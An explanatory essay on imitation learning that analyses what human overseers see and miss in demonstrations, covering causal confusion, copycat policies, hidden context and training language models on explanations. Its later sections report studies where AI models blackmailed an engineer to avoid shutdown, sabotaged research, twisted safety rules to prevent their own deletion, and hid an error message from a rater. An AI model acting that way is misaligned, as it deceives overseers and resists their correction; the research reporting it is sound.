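# Inferring What a Human Overseer Knows and Misses from Demonstrations

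## What the overseer saw, what was recorded and what the model sees

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of somebody doing it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN among the field's early successes. ALVINN was a small neural network from Carnegie Mellon University that learned in the late 1980s to drive a vehicle by mapping images to driving actions. The person who supplies the recordings, here called the overseer, may do the task herself or judge somebody else's attempts at it. Either way, the recordings contain only what she did, so somebody has to infer what she wanted and what she knew at the time.

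A software engineer approves releases. Her screen lists the automated tests for each new version, with a green or red mark beside each, and she clicks Approve or Hold. One evening she reviews a version in which refunds do not work. The refund test failed in last night's full run, but a configuration rule skipped it for the release page, which shows green. (This can happen on GitHub, the code-hosting service. According to its *status checks* documentation, a skipped job is reported as "Success" and does not block a change, even if the check is required.) She clicks Approve. The company's dataset then gets a new line with the version number, the results of every test run, including the failure, and the word "approved".

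Several explanations fit that line in the dataset. She may not have known about the failure. A colleague may have mentioned it over lunch, and she thought refunds could wait until Monday. She may have misread last night's log, or meant to click Hold and hit the button beside it. Even if she didn't know about the failure, she might have approved anyway had she known. Her decision on an evening when the failure did appear on her screen would help settle that, but the line doesn't describe such an evening.

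### The basic terms

A *state*, $s$, is everything about the world at one moment that affects what happens next, including the code, the test results and whether refunds work. An *action*, $a$, is what the overseer or the model does in a state. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reward*, $r(s,a)$, scores a single step by how much somebody wants it, and the *return*, $G = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$, is the total reward over a whole sequence. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions the overseer took in them.

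People rarely see the whole state. They get an *observation*, $o$, which is *partial* when different states can produce the same observation. The overseer then forms a *belief*, $B(s \mid o)$, the probability she gives to each state $s$ after seeing $o$. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes human feedback in a setting where the model has access to the full state, while the human who judges it has only observations and a belief.

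The engineer's policy is therefore really $\pi(a \mid o)$, and this has a consequence for anyone reading her record. Suppose she has nothing to go on except the page. A sound version and a version with broken refunds both show green, so

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{refunds broken}) = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{refunds work}) = \pi(\text{approve} \mid \text{green}).$$

Her approval rate is the same whether she cares a great deal about refunds or not at all, and a thousand more evenings with the same green page would not change that.

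### Three sets of information

This section distinguishes three sets of facts: what the overseer could see, what the dataset holds (the *record*), and what the model receives as input when it acts. These sets can differ in at least three ways.

| Mismatch | In the release case | What a careless reader of the data concludes |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer knows more than the model | A colleague has told her that the refund test itself is faulty and refunds work. The model gets only the red result. | Failed refund tests do not matter. |
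| The model knows more than the overseer | The model reads last night's full log. Her page shows green. | Failed refund tests do not matter. |
| The record omits what both could see | A banner, in view of both her and the working model, announces that the shop takes no refunds this week. Nobody saved the banner. | Failed refund tests do not matter, and the model gets no practice in using the banner. |

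The cases in the first two rows look identical in the dataset, but a model should treat them in opposite ways. When the colleague has vouched for the version, the approval is sound, and a model with the same information should copy it. The model should not copy the approval when the page has hidden a real failure, because it then has more information than the overseer did.

Osa and colleagues give a physical example of the first mismatch, in which a human demonstrator walks round an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not detect. The robot then learns to make the same detour when nothing is in the way. They also note that, conversely, a robot may record its surroundings more accurately and at a higher rate than the person teaching it.

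A fact can also affect the data when neither the overseer nor the model sees it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Pricing experts set a profit margin based on seasonal patterns and outside events, neither of which is in the dataset. The actual prices also vary with operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin. Anyone who copies the recorded prices therefore copies expert judgment mixed with cost fluctuations that no expert intended. In a toy version of this problem, the methods that lumped the two hidden influences together failed to imitate the expert correctly.

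Missing information also makes careful people look erratic. The engineer might hold every version during the holiday sales and otherwise approve every version with a green page. In a record without the calendar, the engineer appears to approve most green versions and hold a few for no reason. Economists have long explained apparent randomness this way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the field's standard assumption that a person chooses deterministically, and that the choice looks random because the outside observer has only part of what the person saw.

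This matters a good deal for ordinary imitation learning, at least for its guarantees. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, point out that the popular methods assume the data include everything the expert used to choose. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise states that the performance guarantees hold if the expert's inputs match the imitator's.

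Records contain the least information about where the overseer looked. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 proposed code changes from 182 GitHub projects, using reviewers' comments as a stand-in for attention. With each extra file in a change, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. But a file may have no comments because it was correct, because the reviewer read it without commenting, or because she missed it. Comments were also a weak sign that a file was protected from bugs, since files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later.

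### Four sources of a demonstrated error

Suppose the approval was an error, meaning the engineer would take it back if she knew all the facts. The error could have happened in four ways.

- The fact was not visible. The page showed green and she had no other source.
- The fact was visible and she did not recognise it. The failure was on the page, forty rows down, and she scrolled past.
- She held a false belief about how things work. She saw that the system had skipped the test and took this to mean that the new version could not affect refunds.
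- She slipped. She knew about the failure, meant to hold the version, and clicked the wrong button.

Indifference to refunds is not on the list because it is not an error by her own standards. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) similarly distinguishes errors, which are unintended, from violations, in which somebody knowingly breaks a rule, usually to get the job done.

The overseer may not have known a fact from the second source, even though it was in front of her, because people who inspect things for a living can miss what they look at. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review, describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight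 at it. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in fingerprints and found that professional analysts missed a large one more often than novices did. They attributed this to skill, since experts filter out what is irrelevant to the match, and the gorilla was largely irrelevant. This is a fair defence of the analysts, but it also means that an expert may not take in everything on her screen.

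Position on the screen also affects what an overseer notices. In the code-review experiment of *First Come First Served* (2022), developers had 64% lower odds of finding a defect when it was in the file shown last. An *observation model* describes what the overseer sees in each state of the world. A model based only on the page layout therefore overestimates what the overseer sees.

In *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016) classified 200 consecutive cases from a German system for reporting medical incidents. They used Mica Endsley's scheme, which separates failures to perceive a fact (including cases where the fact was unavailable), failures to comprehend it, and failures to project what would happen next. Perception accounted for 38.0% of the cases, comprehension for 31.5% and projection for 12.0%. Perception failures therefore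 made up a little under half of the awareness errors, whereas *Cognitive States Matter*, a paper on driver awareness, cites a figure of about 76% for aviation. The coding of the German cases is unlikely to explain that gap, because Schulz and colleagues classified any linked chain of errors under its most basic level, which if anything raised the share for perception. The proportions found in one job should therefore not be assumed to hold in another.

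The two experts agreed in 90% of cases on whether an awareness error had occurred, but in only 66.9% on its level. One incident shows why the level is hard to judge. A nurse told an anaesthetist that the syringe of remifentanil, a painkiller, was ready. It held clear fluid, and the unopened ampoule of the drug lay beside it. The anaesthetist connected the syringe, and the patient's heart rate and blood pressure rose because nobody had added the drug. Schulz and colleagues classed this as over-reliance on a default assumption, but they also noted that the anaesthetist may not have noticed the ampoule and that the nurse's message was unclear. HSE also warns that an error can be hard to place in a single category. These experts had written accounts of what happened. A dataset of clicks contains far less information, so any label in a training set, such as "slip" or "did not know", ought to carry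 a probability.

### Three aims

The model's purpose determines what an analyst needs to know about the engineer. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) divides the field into methods that learn how an expert acts and methods that try to infer why. For the release case, the question of why the engineer acts needs to be split into two.

The first aim is to reproduce her actions. *Behavioural cloning* trains a model to predict the demonstrated action from the recorded situation, with a penalty for giving that action a low probability. The method does not assume that she was right, or even sensible. Rawat and Rust observe that one can learn a decision rule from enough pairs of states and actions without assuming that the actions were optimal.

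The second aim is to infer her goals. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, looks for a reward function that would make her actions sensible. It assumes that she was at least roughly pursuing some reward, and it is useful when circumstances change. In an example from Rawat and Rust, Denmark's tax on new cars had long been so high, and had varied so little, that past purchases alone could not show what a cut would do. Economists estimated what car owners wanted and then simulated their choices under other tax rates.

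The third aim is to infer the overseer's goals together with the information behind them. This requires an observation model and a *belief model*, which describes what she concludes from what she sees.

The three aims lead to different predictions once the company repairs the release page so that skipped tests show up in red. If the dataset is full of evenings like the one above, a clone that has learned to approve versions with a failed refund test keeps approving them. IRL that assumes the engineer saw every test result infers that she puts little value on refunds, and predicts that she will approve even with the red mark in front of her. An analyst who allows for the green page can conclude that she may value refunds highly, in which case she will now click Hold. This last reading is the most useful if it is right, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because an analyst who is free to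 assign her any beliefs can excuse almost any action by supposing that she did not know. How far one approval should move the analyst towards ignorance or indifference as the explanation depends on the probabilities assigned to each beforehand.

### A judgment is also an action

Much of the human data behind current language models consists of judgments: a person reads two answers and marks the better one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that judgments and demonstrations fit one description. In both, the person picks an option $c$ from a set $C$, and better options are more likely:

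$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, G(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, G(c'))}.$$

Here $G(c)$ is the return of the behaviour that the option stands for, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Researchers call such a chooser *Boltzmann-rational*. She picks at random when $\beta = 0$, and when $\beta = 1$ and the returns of two options differ by 2, she picks the better one about 88% of the time. For a comparison, $C$ contains the two answers on the screen, while for a demonstration it contains everything the person could have done. Switching off a robot is also a choice of this kind, because the person chooses a future in which the robot stops over one in which it carries on.

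A judgment is a choice, so everything said about the engineer's click applies to it. Lang and colleagues replace the true return in the formula with the return the person *expects*, given her belief. In their simplest example, an assistant tries to install graphics software, the installation fails, and the assistant's commands send the error message where the person will not see it. When she compares this attempt with one that displays its error, she prefers the clean screen, which is reasonable given what she saw, but her rating rewards the assistant for hiding the error.

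To use the formula, an analyst also has to find out what the overseer could have chosen instead. Jeon and colleagues warn that the analyst may get these options wrong because nobody writes them down in a demonstration. If company policy had greyed out the Hold button that evening, the engineer's approval carries no information about refunds, whatever was on her screen.

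## What a model learns by copying actions

Behavioural cloning reproduces what the overseer did. The data are $N$ pairs, each with an input $x_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the overseer took, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make one number, the *loss*, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i).$$

A record adds about 0.11 to the sum if the model gave the overseer's action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model gave it 0.1. The formula has no term for the overseer's reasons or what happened after she acted.

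Anything in the input that helps to predict the action therefore lowers the loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the lowest loss anyone can reach is the conditional entropy $H(A \mid X)$, which measures how uncertain the action remains to somebody who knows the input. A further input $Z$ can only lower this floor or leave it where it was:

$$H(A \mid X, Z) \le H(A \mid X).$$

The inequality holds whether $Z$ is the engineer's reason for approving a release, a result of her approval, or something that tends to accompany it.

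Suppose the company's system books a deployment slot the moment the engineer clicks Approve, and saves the record a minute later. Every approved version in the dataset then has a slot and every held version has none. A clone can predict all her decisions from this one field, with almost zero loss, without using any test results. In live use, the clone has to decide before the system books a slot, so it holds every version.

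### When copying is enough

A model can copy the engineer's decisions without a theory of why she made them if it receives the information she had, it sees the kinds of release she saw, and she was good at the job. A clone with a low loss will then approve and hold releases much as she would.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that a misleading cue does no damage when the training and test situations have the same distribution, because the cue keeps working in the test. Suppose one senior programmer's versions almost always pass, so his name predicts approval. A clone that relies on his name does well for as long as he keeps writing good code.

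Releases come fairly close to this, since tonight's approval has little effect on which version arrives tomorrow. Driving is harder, because the model's own actions affect what it sees next. If a clone has a 1% chance at each step of entering a situation that no demonstrator encountered, the chance that it has avoided this for 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how small departures from the expert's behaviour compound until the model faces inputs unlike its training data.

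A clone also copies the overseer's mistakes, such as approving broken refunds when the page is green. It has succeeded if the company wanted a copy of her, but not if it wanted working refunds.

### More input, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues use a driving example to show how a model can learn the wrong cue. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A gets an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Model B gets the same image with the dashboard masked. Both models predict the recorded actions well, but only model B drives well on the road.

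In the recordings, a pedestrian steps out, the driver brakes, and the light comes on. The driver keeps her foot down for a while, so the light is already on in most of the frames that show her braking. The light is also easier for a network to detect than a pedestrian, because it stays in a fixed place and a pedestrian could be anywhere in the picture. Model A gets a low loss by predicting "brake" whenever the light is on. Once model A is driving, though, the light comes on only if model A brakes, so when a pedestrian steps out, the light is off and model A doesn't brake.

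In causal inference notation, the recordings show $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$, which is close to 1. Model A needed $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$, the probability that the driver brakes when somebody else switches the light on. That probability is no higher than usual, because the light is an effect of braking. De Haan and colleagues call this mistake causal misidentification, but Wen and colleagues call it *causal confusion*, after the title of the De Haan paper.

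The car was an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same fault in simulated tasks, including the standard control problems MountainCar and Hopper and the Atari game Pong. Some clones received the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in Pong appeared as a small number on the screen. For the others, the experimenters replaced that input with random noise or left the screen unchanged. All the clones predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The clones without the extra input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the clones with the extra number predicted the expert better but played worse, so a developer who chose by prediction score would have chosen the wrong one.

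De Haan and colleagues also cite earlier results by Wang and others, who trained driving models in the video game GTA-V with and without a history of the car's own recent positions.

| Model's input | Prediction error on held-out recordings | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

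The collision counts vary widely, so they would be weak evidence alone. But all three measures of driving got worse with history, while prediction got better.

The remedy in *Causal Confusion* is to test possible causes of the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues train one network under random masks, each hiding some of the inputs, so that the network contains a policy for each of the $2^n$ guesses about which of the $n$ inputs matter. They then test the guesses either by letting the policies act and seeing which inputs go with a high total reward, or by finding the states where the policies disagree most and asking the expert what she would do there. On MountainCar and Hopper, letting the policies act identified the true causes within tens of episodes. GAIL, a rival method that adjusts a policy through trial runs until its behaviour resembles the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes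 on Hopper.

Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games. The method also needs inputs that separate into distinct factors, and de Haan and colleagues tested it only in simulations where they had planted the misleading input. More importantly, neither kind of test can be run with only a finished dataset, because one needs a reward signal and the other needs an expert who still answers questions. De Haan and colleagues note that inferring causes from passive observation alone is impossible in general.

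### The copycat problem

Wen and colleagues studied what they consider the most common form of causal confusion, in which a model repeats its own last action. For example, when a driver waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green, the recorded actions are a long run of "brake" followed by a long run of "throttle". A model that sees the last two video frames can often infer the previous action and predict it again.

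Suppose the model makes 100 predictions over a recording in which the action changes once. Repeating the previous action is right 99 times, and a model that gives the repeat a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of about 0.06. A model that uses the traffic light instead, but misreads its colour 5% of the time, has a loss of about 0.20 at best. Training therefore favours the model that repeats the previous action, and when that model drives, it stays stopped indefinitely after the light turns green.

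Wen and colleagues looked for this behaviour by cloning experts on six simulated robot tasks, giving the clones only joint positions at two successive moments. They then trained another network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts' in all six tasks, and some clones trained to control HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

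Deleting the history is a poor solution because a single moment does not show how fast anything is moving. In five of the six tasks, clones given two moments scored higher than those given one. On HalfCheetah, the average rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert. Wen and colleagues kept the history and trained the network against an adversary, a second model trained to predict the previous action from the network's internal summary of the input. The adversary also received the current action, so that training would not push the network to discard information the two actions share. On Walker2D, a walking robot task, the score rose from 592 to 1,296, still far below the expert's 2,428. The gains on tasks with image inputs were not yet significant. Unlike the method of de Haan and colleagues, this one needs only recorded data, but that is only because Wen and colleagues already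 knew which cue to suppress.

The problem has persisted in driving research. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested a motion planner trained on real traffic recordings from Waymo, the self-driving-car company. They ran it in a *closed loop*, so the planner's own decisions moved the car and determined its next input. The planner reached the destination in 51% of 3,888 recorded scenarios. Zhou and colleagues then kept the first second of each recording and added new destinations, such as one that required a left turn where the original driver had gone straight. The planner reached the destination in 21% of the resulting scenarios, of which there were about 9,100.

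Some of that drop occurs because the planner proposes six paths and follows the most probable one, regardless of the new destination. When Zhou and colleagues had it follow whichever path came nearest to the destination, it reached 31% of destinations. A version that combined the planner with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal, reached 50%. At least half of the destinations were therefore reachable in the simulator, so difficulty alone does not explain the planner's 31%. The combined version is not a full solution, because it collided in 22% of scenarios and left the road in 27%, compared with 16% and 9% for imitation alone.

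### Demonstrations that include reasons

Developers often train chatbots by cloning as well. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model on example replies using the loss above, with the next token as the action. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, the loss is $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $y_t$.

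A model that copies actions can also learn the wrong cue. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to train Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified. Each training example was reasonable on its own, but nearly all of them called for a clarifying question, and the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

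The examples can also include an explanation, in which case the sum covers the words of the explanation as well as the decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that in fictional scenarios, AI models from several developers sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It tried using explanations to address this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various datasets and measured how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime.

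The researchers first had Claude generate scenarios much like the tests, and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on these refusals reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated replies with additional instructions, for example to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, and deleted those instructions before training. In these replies the assistant still refused but was more likely to discuss the ethics. With the best set of instructions, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and enlarging the dataset to about 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%.

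The most efficient dataset looked much less like the tests. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act on more of the network without human approval. Training on three million tokens of such advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

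To make the advice data, Claude drafted and revised a dilemma, wrote a reply, and then rewrote the reply to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's *constitution*, a document describing how Claude should behave. Misbehaviour was 2% when the researchers left out the revision of the dilemma and 19% when they left out the rewriting of the reply, which is almost as high as without this training.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations of good behaviour are often insufficient and that teaching the principles behind it can work better. The results fit this, but the datasets differed in more than whether they included reasons. An instruction to be transparent and defer to humans also changes the tone of a reply and the alternatives it suggests, and a rewrite can improve the advice as well as the explanation. Some of the ordinary refusals also gave reasons. In one published example, the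 assistant declines to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity. Dataset size probably doesn't explain the results, since a subset of the comparisons gave similar results with exactly 8,000 transcripts each. A cleaner test of the reasons would take the best replies and delete only the explanations.

The developer also wrote the tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios close to the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind's study provides some outside support. Its researchers adapted Anthropic's method for generating data, trained Gemini on replies that displayed desired traits, and found mild to significant improvements on all four of their safety tests, which included long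 conversations with a simulated client who has delusions. They compared the trained model with one that had none of this data, so the results support the recipe as a whole more than the explanations in particular.

### Supplying the reason beforehand

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Spec Midtraining* that fine-tuning can fail because demonstrations don't fully specify how the model should generalise. Before fine-tuning the model on demonstrations, they train it on synthetic documents, such as memos and blog posts, that discuss its *model spec*, a statement of how it should behave and why.

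In the simplest experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, read documents about different specs. One spec attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed those cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy later preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

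Bayes' rule shows why the chats could not settle the matter. Let $D$ be the cheese data and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the two values:

$$\frac{P(v_1 \mid D)}{P(v_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid v_1)}{P(D \mid v_2)} \times \frac{P(v_1)}{P(v_2)}.$$

Both values predict the cheese choices equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1, and more of the same chats would leave it at 1. The answer then depends on the second ratio, which represents the model's bias toward one value over the other before training on the chats. Training a neural network is not literally Bayesian updating, but the documents in effect changed the second ratio.

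The demonstrations did help, since copies that read the documents but trained on general chats that did not involve cheese generalised less well. According to The Decoder's news report on the research, *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents also had to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value. Mentioning the two together was not enough.

This is good evidence that a reason supplied in advance can steer what a model learns from ambiguous actions. But the method doesn't reveal the overseer's actual reason, so the developer has to know it already. If the person who chose the cheeses was thinking about the price, the second copy learned something false about her from the American documents, and the cheese data didn't correct it.

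Li and colleagues also tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B. Each acted as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and had a chance to do something harmful to prevent this. Training on documents followed by demonstrations cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training only on demonstrations that included written-out reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. At the largest scale, up to 80,000 examples, these demonstrations alone also brought Qwen3-32B's rate close to zero. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the amount of data needed in such cases, although a test on which both methods score near zero cannot show whether one would work better on a harder test.

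A further comparison, by Li and colleagues, deals with the quality problem better than *Teaching Claude Why* does. It used three specs with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added enough detailed subrules to match the length of the version with reasons. All three used the same amount of training data. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, so some of the benefit came from detail alone. The reasons did more than the subrules to stop models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

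The two Anthropic studies are not independent, since Kutasov and Sara Price worked on both.

### Whether the effect lasts

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published two months before these studies, reported a largely negative result. Its researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) describing fictional AIs that behave well. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks.

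On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, with the one given documents about good AIs scoring highest. In most of the chat tests, documents about good and bad AIs produced similar results, both at least as good as no documents. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly, though the copy given documents about bad AIs did better on one benchmark of concern for human well-being. The researchers suggest that any documents about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly.

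This did not test model spec midtraining, because the documents were about fictional AIs and no safety fine-tuning followed that could have connected them to the model's own conduct. The documents did explain why each AI had rejected the alternative, so including reasons was not sufficient. OpenAI also ran a blackmail test adapted from Anthropic's, and the good documents helped there. Differences in the tests may partly explain why Anthropic's results were successful and OpenAI's were disappointing.

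Later training can also undo the effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that the advantage from its documents had disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness and may itself have maintained the effect. OpenAI's consisted of tasks like mathematics and coding. The Decoder reports that Li and colleagues had not tested their method against reinforcement learning.

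### Stated reasons and actual reasons

A model trained on explanations learns to produce them but may not act on them. Google DeepMind's researchers found that their early document-trained models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. By "reasoning", they mean the explanation shown to the user. They had switched off the model's private working in these datasets, so the results provide little evidence about how the model reached its decisions.

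In *Model Spec Midtraining*, models twisted safety rules, showing how a stated reason can be an excuse. The Decoder describes models that called their own deletion an irreversible action, then cited a rule against irreversible actions to justify preventing it. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader worried that a model which already has a sense of itself might treat the training documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and play along. A co-author replied that models normally train on the documents before learning that they are assistants, but acknowledged that the email-agent tests used models that had already learned this.

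The cheese experiment avoids some of this problem because it tests what the models prefer in new areas instead of how they explain themselves. The same approach would work for the engineer. If she writes in her notes that she holds versions to protect refunds, a developer can give the trained model a version that breaks refunds but passes every other test, and see whether the model holds it.

But her notes can only contain what she knew. For the evening when the page hid the failed refund test, she would honestly write "approved, all tests green". A model trained on that note, with the full log in its input, would learn to give a reason inconsistent with the log.

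## When the overseer and the model have different information

The engineer can also have information the model lacks. For example, a colleague might tell her that a failed refund test is faulty, so she approves the version. The colleague's remark is *hidden context*, $c$, which is information the overseer used that is missing from the model's input.

### The averaged policy

Let $\pi_E(a \mid x, c)$ be the overseer's policy, where $x$ is what the model sees as well. For any given $x$, the clone's average loss is $-\sum_a P(a \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, which is lowest when $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ equals $P(a \mid x)$, the frequency of each action in the data. The law of total probability then gives

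$$\pi_\theta(a \mid x) = P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, \pi_E(a \mid x, c).$$

The clone therefore learns the overseer's policy averaged over the hidden context, and more data only makes the average more exact.

Suppose the colleague vouches for the version on 30% of the evenings when the refund test is red. The engineer approves on those evenings and holds on the rest. The clone gives Approve a probability of 30% whenever the test is red. If it picks actions at random with these probabilities, it approves 30% of the versions whose refunds are broken. If it always takes the most likely action, it holds every version with a red test, which is safer but delays all the sound ones.

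Averaging is riskier when the action is a quantity, such as a steering angle. For example, a driver might hear on the radio which side of a roadblock is open and steer to that side. A clone without the radio, trained to minimise squared error, learns to steer midway between left and right, toward the roadblock.

### The two doors

A prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The overseer can see where it is and always opens the correct door. A model trained to imitate the overseer, but which cannot see the prize, opens each door half the time and wins 0.5 on average.

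Now suppose anyone can pay 0.1 to look behind a door first. An agent that looks always finds the prize and earns $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. But the overseer had no need to look, so looking never appears in the demonstrations, and the clone gives it zero probability even though looking would be worthwhile at any price below 0.5.

The *imitation gap* is the overseer's expected return minus the imitator's. It is 0.5 for the clone and 0.1 for the agent that looks. (Some researchers use the term for the difference in information itself.) *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a larger gap, adapted from a classic problem. One door hides gold worth 10, the other hides a tiger worth −100, and listening at the doors gives a reward of −1. If listening always reveals where the tiger is, an agent that listens gets a return of about 9, while a clone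 that opens doors at random averages about −45.

They also describe a fruit-picking robot that learns from people. The pickers reach for fruit that looks ripe and leave it on the branch if it feels hard. The robot can't feel the fruit, so when it is unsure whether a piece is ripe, it should turn it and inspect the other side, something the pickers never demonstrate.

### When copying can still match the overseer

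Some hidden context is harmless. If the engineer holds a few versions because she has a headache, and her headaches are unrelated to whether refunds work, a clone that holds the same share of versions at random gets the same results on average.

Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into an exact condition on a *causal diagram*, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. One of their diagrams describes motorway traffic filmed by a drone. A driver chooses an acceleration, $X$, based on $Z$, the speeds and positions of her car and the car in front, and $L$, the tail light of the car in front. Arrows run from $Z$ and $L$ to $X$, and from $X$, $Z$ and $L$ to $Y$, a score for how well she drove. The drone films from above, so the data contain $Z$ and $X$ but not the tail light, and nobody records the score.

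To apply the condition, we delete the arrows that leave $X$, because they carry the effect of the action itself. We then look for a set of variables that the model can observe, none of them caused by the action, that blocks every remaining route between $X$ and $Y$. If such a set exists, a model that copies the driver's choices given those variables will match her results. Otherwise, no policy derived from the data is guaranteed to match them in every world that fits the diagram.

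In the motorway diagram, the route $X \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y$ remains open because the tail light $L$, the only variable that could block it, is unseen. Zhang and colleagues give a numerical case in which every variable is 0 or 1 and the driver always scores 1. Her actions look like coin tosses to someone who knows only $Z$, and any policy based on $Z$ scores 0.5. If the tail light, like the headache, affected her action but not the score, copying her choices given $Z$ would be enough to match her score.

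The model sometimes has to ignore something it can see. In a simulated variant, the data also show whether a car on the left brakes. Both the hidden light and the weather influence that braking, and the weather also affects the score. Once you know the left car braked, the light and the weather become informative about each other, because if one did not cause the braking, the other probably did. Including the braking therefore links the driver's action to the score through the light and the weather. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each clone's distribution of scores lay from the driver's. The distance was 0.0018 for the clone that used only the front car's speed and 0.2937 for the one that also used the left car's braking. Here the extra input harms even a single decision, whereas the dashboard light in the earlier driving example caused harm over a sequence of actions.

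When the diagram rules out a guarantee, the frequencies in the data may still help. Zhang and colleagues look for an observed *surrogate*, a variable that carries all of the action's influence on the score. Suppose refund complaints are the surrogate for releases, and 70% of recorded weeks have none. If the data imply that policy A would give 90% complaint-free weeks and policy B 40%, then following A 60% of the time and B otherwise reproduces the 70%, since $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. In a test with images of handwritten digits, this approach came within 0.0634 of the expert's distribution, compared with 0.1900 for simple cloning.

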